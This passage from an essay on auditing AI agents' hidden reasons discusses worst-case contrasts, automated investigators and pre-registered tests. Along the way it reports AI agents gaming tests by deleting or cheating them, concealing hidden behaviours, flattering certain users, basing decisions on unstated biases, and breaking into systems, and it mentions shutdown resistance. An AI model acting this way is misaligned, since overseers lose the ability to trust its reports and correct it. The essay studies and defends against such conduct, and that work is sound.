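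Interactions may account for some of the rest. The researchers left them out of the statistical model and tested only a few, all involving whether the unsanctioned action would work. They found none significant and expected most interactions to be smaller than the main effects. That may be true on average, but twelve factors form 66 pairs, and two reasons could mask each other in one model or environment without changing the average much.

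A poor fit can at least show investigators that something is missing. Even a company that knew nothing about commissions could notice this in the purchasing agent's choice of A. C was cheaper than A and delivered just as fast, so no rule that rewarded only low prices and quick delivery could have chosen A.

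## What does testing against the least favourable comparison add?

Only the comparison between suppliers A and C shows that price and speed can't explain why the purchasing agent chose A, and it is easy to overlook in a list of twenty. An auditor could look for such a comparison deliberately by naming a suspected reason, searching the permitted comparisons for the one in which that reason makes the largest difference, and reporting it. This comparison is called the least favourable contrast, or the worst-case foil.

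### The largest effect and the typical one

Language models vary from run to run, so the auditor has to compare probabilities. Call the suspected reason r, and the situation in which the auditor tests it the context, c. The effect of r in that context is

e(r, c) = p(act, r present) − p(act, r absent).

*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) measures a sentence's influence on an AI agent in much this way, by how far removing it shifts the probability of the agent's action. An audit of the least favourable contrast repeats the measurement in many contexts and reports

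the maximum of e(r, c) over all admissible c,

beside a typical value, such as the average over contexts weighted by how often each one comes up in use.

The purchasing agent follows a fixed rule, so its probabilities are all 0 or 1. Suppose an auditor offers it A and one rival at a time, with and without the commission term in its rule. Against B, D and E, it picks A either way, so the commission has an effect of 0. Against C, it picks A with the term and C without it, so the effect is 1. Across the four rivals, the maximum effect is 1 and the average is 0.25. If the developer pads the list with sixteen more suppliers that pay the commission and that A beats with or without the term, the average falls to 0.05 but the maximum stays at 1.

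A developer who says that the agent chose on price and speed alone makes a claim about every comparison, namely that deleting the commission term would never change the choice. Nineteen comparisons in which nothing changed fit that claim, but they fit the agent's real rule equally well. The comparison with C fits only the real rule. (A more careful developer would say that the agent chooses *mainly* on price and speed, and one counterexample can't refute that.)

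Who picks the comparison also matters a lot. In the earlier example, half of all agents act on a hidden reason that shows up in half of all comparisons. When the developer could report the best of ten comparisons, a clean report left the probability of a hidden reason at almost 50%. If a critic picks the worst of the same ten and it is still clean, that probability falls to about 0.1%, because an agent with a hidden reason would pass all ten only once in 1,024 times. Real comparisons overlap, so a real audit would be less conclusive.

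A large maximum effect doesn't show how often the reason matters. Suppose a notice that a colleague will read the changes lowers a coding agent's rate of deleting tests by 70 percentage points in one kind of project, but has no effect in others. If that kind of project makes up 1% of the agent's work, leaving out the notice raises the rate by at most 70 points and by 0.7 points on average. A company deciding whether to use the agent needs both figures.

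The maximum also doesn't show that the reason affected the case that prompted the audit, which may have been one of the other 99%. For example, changing the start-up's country moved Kimi K2.5's disclosures by 16 points in a stripped-down version of the funding email but by only 6 in the original. The smaller figure is the better guide to the country's effect in the original email.

### Which comparisons to admit

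Almost any consideration is decisive against some far-fetched foil. Suppose the purchasing agent also gave A a tenth of a point because its name comes first in the alphabet. A leads its closest rival by about 2 points, so the bonus doesn't change which of the five offers wins. But an auditor who is free to invent suppliers could add one that trails A by 0.05 points, and A would lose the order to it without the bonus. The same is true of anything that adds to A's score, so with no limit on the foils, the maximum would always be 1.

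The same difficulty affects software that already uses a maximum. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for the steps that made an AI agent fail at a task. For each step, a language model proposes K replacements, and the agent redoes the rest of the task with each one. The step scores 1 if any of the K attempts succeeds, and 0 otherwise. A larger K can therefore raise a step's score but never lower it, and with enough attempts, a step that didn't cause the failure may score 1 by luck. *CausalFlow* asks for minimal edits, which should at least discourage replacements that do the whole task.

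An admissibility rule limits the search. For a past incident, the natural rule is to admit only the options that were available, here the five offers. For a decision about future use, it makes more sense to admit the situations the system is likely to meet. Both rules exclude the invented supplier, though neither identifies the one right comparison that some philosophers have looked for.

People can slant these rules too. The developer might admit only "approved suppliers", a list that leaves out C because C pays no commission. Or it might admit only situations that make up at least 2% of past use, which would exclude the projects where the notice had its 70-point effect. A critic might want to admit anything a user could conceivably type.

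An auditor can reduce the problem by reporting the maximum under both a narrow rule and a broad one, and identifying the comparisons that only the broad rule allows. Readers can discount the commission if it is decisive only against imaginary competitors of approved suppliers. If it is decisive against a real offer that the developer's rule excluded, they should ask why the rule excluded it.

It also helps to search just as hard for the effect of something harmless, such as the alphabet. If the auditor can make the alphabet look decisive under the same rule, the rule is too loose for the result about the commission to mean much. Under the five-offer rule, the alphabet scores 0 and the commission scores 1. But price and speed also score 1, against E and B, if we count a tie as losing the order. So the test shows that the commission can decide an order, but it doesn't show that the commission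 matters more than price.

### False alarms from searching

Someone who searches through enough comparisons will find an apparent effect even when there is none. At the usual 5% level, a test of a reason with no effect still gives a positive result one time in twenty. Over twenty independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Searching for the context with the largest effect also exaggerates that effect. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test in half its runs, with or without a notice about a colleague. An auditor tries twenty contexts, each with 100 runs with the notice and 100 without it. The true effect is zero in every context, but the largest measured effect will average about 13 percentage points, because the auditor is selecting the context where chance raised the measurement most.

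Fresh confirmation runs solve this problem. The auditor takes the context that looked worst, runs both versions again, and reports only the new results. If there is no real effect, the new runs will give a false alarm only 5% of the time, no matter how many contexts the auditor searched. The new estimate won't be inflated either, because the auditor didn't choose it for being large. An auditor who can't do new runs can use a stricter threshold instead. Dividing the 5% by twenty gives a threshold of 0.25% for each comparison, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% but misses more of the smaller effects.

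Neither method helps if the edit changed more than one thing, so somebody still has to read the edits. For example, when researchers turned a serious test into a casual guessing game, they also made it look more like a puzzle, and fresh runs would have reproduced both changes.

### Automated investigators

Searching by hand is slow, and recent projects have used language models instead. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that affect a model's decisions but don't appear in its stated reasons. A language model read 30 job, loan or university applications and suggested features that might matter. It then wrote two versions of many other applications, one with a suggested feature and one without, and the researchers compared the acceptance rates.

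The researchers tested seven models, all older than today's best. In one test, they changed only a sentence about a loan applicant's religion. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, its explanations cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when rejecting one and as outweighed by good credit when approving the other. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect that religion had affected the decision.

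The 3.7 points are an average over all the applications, so the researchers searched for hidden reasons but not yet for the context in which each reason matters most. Religion probably mattered more for applicants close to the borderline. An auditor could look for those applicants, but would need to run each version several times, because the researchers collected only one response per version and some individual decisions would have changed by chance.

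Arcuschin and colleagues tried to address both problems with searching. They divided the 5% threshold by the number of features tested, and each test used between 766 and 2,500 applications, far more than the 30 that a language model had used to suggest the features. A second language model rejected edits that seemed to change something else as well, which removed 42% of the suggested features. The second model in effect enforces an admissibility rule, but it rejects some admissible edits and accepts some inadmissible ones. When the researchers planted secret biases in a model, the search found 85% of them and always got the direction right. But it can find only biases involving features that the first language model suggests.

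In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an automated investigator finds a behaviour that nobody has described to it. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to confess when asked. One model praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated other users normally. Ordinary questioning tended to miss this because the model behaved normally until the user mentioned Anthropic. The investigator found the contrast with a tool that had the model write users' messages itself. Some of these messages began by saying that the user worked at Anthropic, and the model responded with flattery when the investigator sent them back.

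The investigator identified 35.5% of the hidden behaviours with ordinary questioning alone and 58.0% with the best tool. So a search that finds nothing gives only modest reassurance. If half of all models had a hidden behaviour and the search found it 58% of the time, a model that passed would still have a 30% chance of having one, even with no false positives. The best tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gains were smaller for models that had learned it from example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had been through the more thorough of two kinds of training in concealment. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

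The investigator also had ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. That is a fair way to measure a search, but an auditor of a real system would have to work out without an answer key which guess, if any, was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes saw the right behaviour and didn't recognise it, and that one tool produced so many false leads that the success rate fell to 22.3%.

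### Who should search?

The developer knows the system best but has little reason to search hard for an embarrassing result. A critic has plenty of reason to search, but also some reason to apply the admissibility rule loosely and skip the confirmation runs. It therefore seems sensible for the developer to state the system's reason, an opponent to look for the comparison that fits that reason worst, and somebody neutral to decide whether the comparison is fair and rerun it.

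Opponents rarely have full access to the system. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require looking inside the original model or querying it repeatedly. It derives the contrast from a question the auditor asks in plain language, then uses a different, openly available model to suggest which parts of the record led to the action. An opponent could use these suggestions to decide which comparisons to request, but somebody with access would still have to run them.

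### A precedent from jury selection

American courts have divided the work in roughly this way since 1986. In a criminal trial, each side may use peremptory strikes to remove some prospective jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky*, the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not strike people because of their race. If a defendant shows grounds for suspicion, the prosecutor must give a race-neutral reason. The defence can then argue that this wasn't the real reason, and the judge decides.

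The defence usually does this by looking for panel members whom the prosecutor accepted even though the stated reason also applied to them. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Dallas murder trial in which prosecutors had struck ten of the eleven eligible black panel members. One of them, Billy Jean Fields, strongly supported the death penalty. A prosecutor said he had struck Fields because Fields would not vote for death if rehabilitation was possible, which misdescribed what Fields had said. Yet prosecutors accepted Sandra Hearn, a white woman who said she believed in the death penalty for criminals beyond rehabilitation. The stated reason applied at least as well to Hearn, so it didn't explain why they struck Fields and not her. The Court considered such comparisons more powerful evidence than the bare statistics.

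The Court also held the prosecutors to the reasons they had given. A lower court had defended the strike of another black panel member, Joe Warren, with a reason of its own, his general ambivalence about the death penalty. The Supreme Court rejected this substitute. The same rule would be useful in AI audits. If the developer says that the agent chose A for its speed and an opponent points to C, the developer shouldn't be able to change the reason to reliability.

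In *Miller-El*, the Court rejected a stricter test that prosecutors would have liked, under which only an identical white juror would count as a comparison. Judge Bea (2008), in *Green v. Lamarque*, quotes the Court's explanation that "potential jurors are not products of a set of cookie cutters", and that requiring an exact match would make the *Batson* rule inoperable. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 possible profiles, and a panel may have only a few dozen people, so a prosecutor could almost always name some difference.

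In *Flowers v. Mississippi*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2019) applied this to a trial in a small town. The prosecutor struck Carolyn Wright, a black prospective juror, partly because she knew several defence witnesses. She had some connection to 34 people involved in the case. Three white prospective jurors he accepted knew 31, 27 and 18 of the people involved, and he asked none of them individual questions about those connections. A rule requiring an exact match would have let him rely on the difference between 34 and 31.

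Courts don't accept every comparison, though. In *Green v. Lamarque*, a prosecutor said he had struck a black woman partly because she had held five jobs, and he had also struck a white person who had held four. The appeals court decided that the two weren't similar enough for this to show even-handed treatment, because her five jobs covered about 28 years and the white person's four covered only six. An admissibility rule can therefore exclude a comparison that helps the accused party, here the prosecutor, as well as one that hurts it.

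Prosecutors can also influence which comparisons are possible. In *Flowers*, the prosecutor asked the five black panel members he struck a total of 145 questions, and the eleven white jurors who served a total of 12. Such uneven questioning can turn up reasons to strike members of one group while leaving few facts about the other to compare. An AI developer could similarly test a system heavily in situations that suit its explanation and keep no records from other situations. This is a good reason to let opponents run new comparisons as well as inspect old ones.

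The Court considered the comparison with Wright alongside other evidence. Over six trials of the same man, the prosecutor had struck 41 of the 42 black panel members he could have struck, and the Court said it didn't need to decide whether any one piece of evidence would have been enough on its own. This caution makes sense because a defence lawyer who compares everyone on a panel will probably find some inconsistency even in an honest prosecutor's choices. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought any competent lawyer would have struck Wright, who also knew the defendant's family and had once been sued by the shop where the victims worked.

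Opponents need a chance to present their comparison in time. In *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a case in which a Mississippi judge had accepted the prosecutor's reasons for striking four black panel members without letting the defence answer them. The Court ruled five to four that the defence must have that chance, and remarked that comparing jurors is often the only way to prove discrimination at this stage. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS grants habeas relief to death row inmate* (2026), the dissenters thought the state court could reasonably find that the defendant had given up the argument, since he didn't compare the jurors until after his conviction. With AI too, an opponent's comparison is most useful before a company relies on the developer's explanation.

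### Where the analogy fails

Courts can't test a prosecutor's decision by repeating it with only the panel member's race changed. They have to compare the panel member with other people who resemble her, so they have to tolerate loose matches. AI auditors can often make closer comparisons. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) finds the step responsible for an AI agent's mistake by changing one step and running the agent again to see whether the outcome changes. It notes that on one benchmark, the best attempts to identify the responsible step were right only about 14% of the time. Because auditors can build close matches and repeat them, they have less excuse than a judge for relying on a loose one.

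A prosecutor also explains his own decision, so when he misstates the facts, a court can treat that as a clue to his motive. A developer is explaining the agent's decision. If the developer's explanation about speed proves false, this may show that the developer was careless or dishonest, but it is little evidence of why the agent decided as it did until someone tests the effect of the commission.

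A court has an easier job than an AI auditor in one respect, because it knows which reason it is looking for. The defence in *Flowers* already knew that race might matter. An AI auditor may not know which reason to suspect, and the contexts to search have no natural limit, whereas only 26 prospective jurors were presented at Flowers's trial.

Courts find the task hard even with a known suspect and a limited panel. *Miller-El v. Dretke*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints an opinion in which Justice Stephen Breyer counted 23 judges who had considered Miller-El's case over 17 years. Six had found a violation and 16 had not. Breyer doubted that any legal test could objectively measure a prosecutor's reasons, which even the prosecutor might not be aware of, and suggested reconsidering peremptory strikes altogether.

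Finally, the law treats a single discriminatory strike as enough to overturn a conviction, so a court doesn't need to know how often a prosecutor would do it again. A company deciding whether to keep an AI agent usually needs to know how often the agent will misbehave. An agent that favours a commission in one order out of a thousand may be worth repairing, while one that does so in every third order has probably already cost the company a lot of money.

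## Can the comparisons be fixed before the test is run?

A developer and its opponent can both change their comparisons once they see how the results are turning out. Scientists have the same problem, and many now pre-register their studies. Before collecting data, they file their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in an archive that records the date. An auditor could do the same with a pre-registered contrast set, which is a list of contrasts, with rules for interpreting the results, that somebody fixes and files before running any test.

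### What to register

The registration should describe the behaviour precisely enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether it occurred. It should also list rival explanations for the behaviour. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) recommends listing two to five besides the one under study, such as role-play or confusion.

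The foils and comparison conditions should be written out word for word. "A notice that someone will check the work" is too vague, because an engineer could write fifty such notices and keep the one that gave the best result. Each reason also needs a predicted result for every condition. If the developer's reason and the opponent's reason have the same predicted results in every condition, the test can't distinguish between them.

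Fixing the number of runs prevents anyone from stopping when the figures look good. The decision rule should cover scoring as well as the final verdict. When Gupta and colleagues rescored existing model answers with different AI judges and slightly different cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) provides a template that also covers the settings that control a model's randomness and the treatment of unreadable answers.

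Finally, the registration should explain how the auditor will report departures. Under a sensible rule in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), if the researchers find a flaw after running an experiment, they leave the original file unchanged.

### A specimen for the purchasing agent

Suppose the company suspects that its purchasing agent chose supplier A for the commission. The developer can't credit price and speed alone, because C is cheaper and just as fast, so it says that A also has the best reliability record. (The agent's rule ignores reliability, but the company doesn't know that.) The developer and an opponent might register the following:

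- Behaviour: the agent orders from A when it sees the five original offers.
- Rival reasons: A's reliability record, according to the developer, or A's commission, according to the opponent.
- Foils: B, C, D and E. The auditor will report what decided A's lead over each.
- Runs: 100 for each condition in the table, with no early stopping. A run that produces no order counts as a run in which A lost.
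- Decision rule: a reason is operative if removing it lowers A's share of orders by at least 20 percentage points. If only removing both reasons does so, they are jointly decisive. If reversing the list does so, the auditor will name no reason until somebody finds out why.
- Departures: the auditor will publish every run, and will list each change to this plan with its date and whether any results were in by then.

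| Condition | Prediction if reliability decided it | Prediction if the commission decided it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original offers | A | A |
| A's commission withdrawn | A | Another supplier |
| A's reliability record removed | Another supplier | A |
| Both removed | Another supplier | Another supplier |
| C pays the same commission as A | A | Another supplier |
| Offers listed in reverse order | A | A |

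With 100 runs on each side, chance alone would produce a fall of 20 points less than 1% of the time. Because the threshold is high, the test could miss a smaller effect, so a fall of 10 points wouldn't rule out the commission as a reason.

Under the agent's actual rule, C would win if A stopped paying the commission, and also if C started paying it. Removing the reliability record would change nothing, so the opponent's predictions would be right in every row. The developer could still talk about B afterwards, but everyone would know it had agreed to a different test.

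### What registration has done for psychology

Registered reports go further than ordinary pre-registration. Reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees in advance to publish the study whatever the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

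They think the gap plausibly exists because registered reports reduce false positives or make negative results more likely to be published. But researchers may also choose this format for hypotheses they are less sure of, so the gap could overstate the format's benefit.

Ordinary pre-registration has a weaker record than registered reports. In *Preregistration in practice*, Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 related studies that weren't pre-registered, and did not find a lower share of positive results among the pre-registered ones. If registered reports work largely because of outside review and the promise to publish, an AI audit would need both. Somebody other than the developer would have to approve the list of comparisons, and somebody would have to be bound to publish the results.

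Researchers also often depart from their plans. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 pre-registrations with the articles that followed. Some 52% of the studies left out a registered hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% changed the direction of one. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues found that mismatches mainly involved how researchers collected data, which statistical models they used and which cases they excluded. In an AI audit, the equivalents would be extra runs, a new scoring method and discarded runs.

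Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) note in *Comparing dream to reality* that following a registered plan may be impossible or even undesirable, but readers who don't check the registration themselves depend on researchers to disclose any changes. Software makes some of this checking easier. The physics study's program stops if a provider returns a different model from the registered one, and an auditor could use a program to compare every prompt with the registered list.

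### Private runs before registration

In psychology, pre-registration depends on the data not existing yet. A psychologist who plans to study 500 people can't easily run the whole study in secret first. But an AI developer can run its own agent thousands of times overnight, pick the ten contrasts that look harmless, and register them in the morning. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning AI tests by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, calls this covert "post-registration". A buyer would learn no more from the registered list than if the developer could disclose whatever it chose.

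Even careful researchers sometimes register an analysis late. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of how well AI models check other models' work, discloses that the researchers registered one analysis a day after computing its result, in a document that said they had registered it first. They have since withdrawn the document.

Thomas and colleagues propose registering a test for a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register it with a rule for which future models qualify. They run the registered test on the first qualifying model to come out.

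Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks where they knew there was no real effect. In one, language models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, although the reviews predated public chatbots. The researchers used 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. Combinations that gave a false result on one model did not give one on the next model 73.9% of the time. For the other task, which involved food diaries, the figure was 72.7%. They also pre-registered their own experiment. Of the seven combinations that had given false results on the previous model, six did not do so on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards.

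This should help with outside researchers who tune their prompts, but it is much less useful when the developer chooses the comparisons. Developers have their next model long before anyone else. An audit also usually concerns a particular model, and its successor may act for different reasons. Finally, the method catches results that depend on one model's quirks, but "A delivers faster than B" would come out the same with any agent that rewarded speed.

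A better safeguard would be to have someone with no earlier access to the agent write some of the contrasts. The developer could also hand over its logs of earlier runs, though an auditor would struggle to prove that they were complete. Carro and colleagues add that requiring even minor changes to a plan can prevent covert post-registration. The developer may have rehearsed the old version, but it can't rehearse the new one before the list of contrasts is fixed.

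### A slanted list in good order

Registering a bad list of comparisons doesn't make it better. Suppose the developer registers its earlier test, which withdraws every commission but leaves out C, predicts that A will still win, and runs the test exactly as planned. A wins, and the result is as misleading as before.

A study that follows an orderly procedure can still contain a mistake. In one part of *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the models read the wrong program 384 times. The automated checks correctly confirmed that the code was identical in every condition, because every condition showed the same wrong program. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post on a related use of the method, also warns that registration doesn't guarantee that a study measures what it is meant to.

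An opponent who helps write the list can make it much harder to slant. Each side would add its own contrasts and predict the results of the other side's. Neither could remove a contrast unless a neutral party agreed that it was inadmissible. In the example, the opponent would add C.

Another option is to register a program that generates contrasts at random. For the purchasing agent, the program could invent pairs of suppliers, drawing their price and speed scores from the whole numbers 1 to 10. Exactly one supplier in each pair would pay the commission, and the agent would choose once with the commission and once without it. The commission would reverse the choice whenever the other supplier was ahead by 1 to 4 points on price and speed, which happens in about 24% of such pairs. Twenty random pairs would all miss the effect only about 0.4% of the time, since

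(1 − 0.2425)²⁰ ≈ 0.004.

The program could take its starting number from a public lottery held after registration, so that neither side can try out different draws. The developer might still slant the program, perhaps by making both suppliers in every pair pay the commission, but an opponent can check a short program more easily than a thousand pairs. Random draws will often miss a reason that matters only in rare situations, so an auditor would still need to search for the least favourable contrast.

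### Leaks and sealed lists

If the auditor publishes the list before the test, the developer could train its agent on the situations in it, or the list could end up in the training data by accident. The agent might then learn to ignore commissions when it sees these five offers, pass the test, and still favour commission-paying suppliers everywhere else.

The auditor can avoid this by keeping the list secret and publishing only its fingerprint. A standard method called SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string. When the auditor releases the list after the test, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that the list hasn't changed. A short list should include some random characters so that the developer can't identify it by guessing likely lists and comparing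 their fingerprints with the published one.

*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the fingerprint of a plan that its researchers froze in a private archive on 26 October 2026, but acknowledges that nobody independent recorded the time. Readers with a copy of the plan can check that it matches the fingerprint, but they have to take the researchers' word that it existed before the runs. An auditor should therefore lodge the fingerprint of its list of comparisons with an outside archive before testing begins. The archive should also show how many fingerprints the auditor has lodged, because otherwise the auditor could lodge ten and reveal only the list that gave the desired result.

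A sealed list may leak as soon as the test starts, because the prompts often pass through the developer's computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for independent audits of AI companies, recommends that developers promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. It also suggests adding canary data, which can later reveal whether a model was trained on the material. The US standards agency NIST has begun a related programme in which developers submit models for testing on datasets kept out of training, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

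Secrecy doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is in a test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, advises testers to report any sign that a model suspects it is being tested. It warns that a model may suspect this without saying so. Making every condition look equally like a test would help, because suspicion then couldn't easily explain a difference between conditions. But suspicion could still hide a difference if it led an agent to ignore commissions in every condition.

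### Incidents nobody foresaw

Anthropic could hardly have registered contrasts for the incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems, because it didn't know the models had internet access. After an incident like this, investigators have to explore. They can try whatever contrasts seem promising, as long as they label the results exploratory, then register the important contrasts and test them again on fresh runs. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, registered one of its experiments after an exploratory stage and before a confirmatory one.

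*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which reports 17 pre-registered experiments, shows why a single list of comparisons at the start may not be enough. The researchers gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test and forbade them from writing code just to pass it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

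The team instructions also contained a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When the researchers gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated. Without this second test, someone might have concluded that being in a team makes agents cheat. A list drawn up before the first experiment could easily have left the sentence out, because its importance became clear only after the researchers compared single agents with teams.

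A company could still register some rules before anything goes wrong. It might commit to replaying every serious incident, removing each reason it cites in turn. It might also commit to letting a named outsider add five conditions and to publishing all the results. The company wouldn't know the comparisons in advance, but it would have less freedom to choose them afterwards.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends pre-registering audit protocols but also letting auditors change the scope of their inquiry as they learn more. Auditors can do both if they record the changes. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) registers its test set-ups before running them, logs 147 amendments and keeps every negative result. A plan with that many amendments may no longer rule out much, but readers can check this in the log.

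### Rules and practice in late 2026

Published guidance on AI testing increasingly recommends pre-registration but doesn't require it. There is no known law, standard or developer's policy that requires anyone to fix an audit's comparisons in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside tests usually take place under confidential contracts, so such a requirement could exist without being public.

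The International Network says that testers consider pre-registration best practice. However, its guidance excludes tests of how AI agents perform and of how likely models are to behave in certain ways, both of which an audit of an agent's reasons would need. The guidance also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires tests to be valid and reproducible, but mentions no duty to register them. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft set of voluntary practices.

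Some testers already pre-register. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by the UK AI Security Institute that it does so to speed up its work while maintaining quality. In their own protocol, they let testers register privately or publicly and ask them to explain every departure from the registered plan in the final report. But few public records show the practice. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered documentation for 635 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), and the field for a pre-registration link was empty for all of them, though some may have a registration that nobody linked.

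*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration should become standard and offers a template. The studies of cheating and of agent groups show that researchers can already preregister their experiments. It would still be unusual for a developer and an opponent to both register their predictions before an audit of a single action.

Gupta and colleagues' position paper sets out what evidence different claims about misaligned AI need. Observing a behaviour is enough to claim that it occurs. To claim that it has harmful effects, researchers must show those effects across reasonable variations in the setting. To claim that they know why it happens, they must change the suspected cause and test other explanations. The paper suggests that, by this standard, the experiments on shutdown resistance may not yet establish self-preservation as the cause.

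The paper accepts that weaker evidence can justify precautions such as closer monitoring, and it supports exploratory work that is clearly labelled. Its checklist asks researchers to state their decision rule, list rival explanations, test them and report which remain plausible. But the paper tells researchers to use the checklist before submitting their work, which may be long after the last run, and doesn't ask them to file any of it in advance. If they filled it in and filed it with an archive before the first run, they would have much of what a registration requires.
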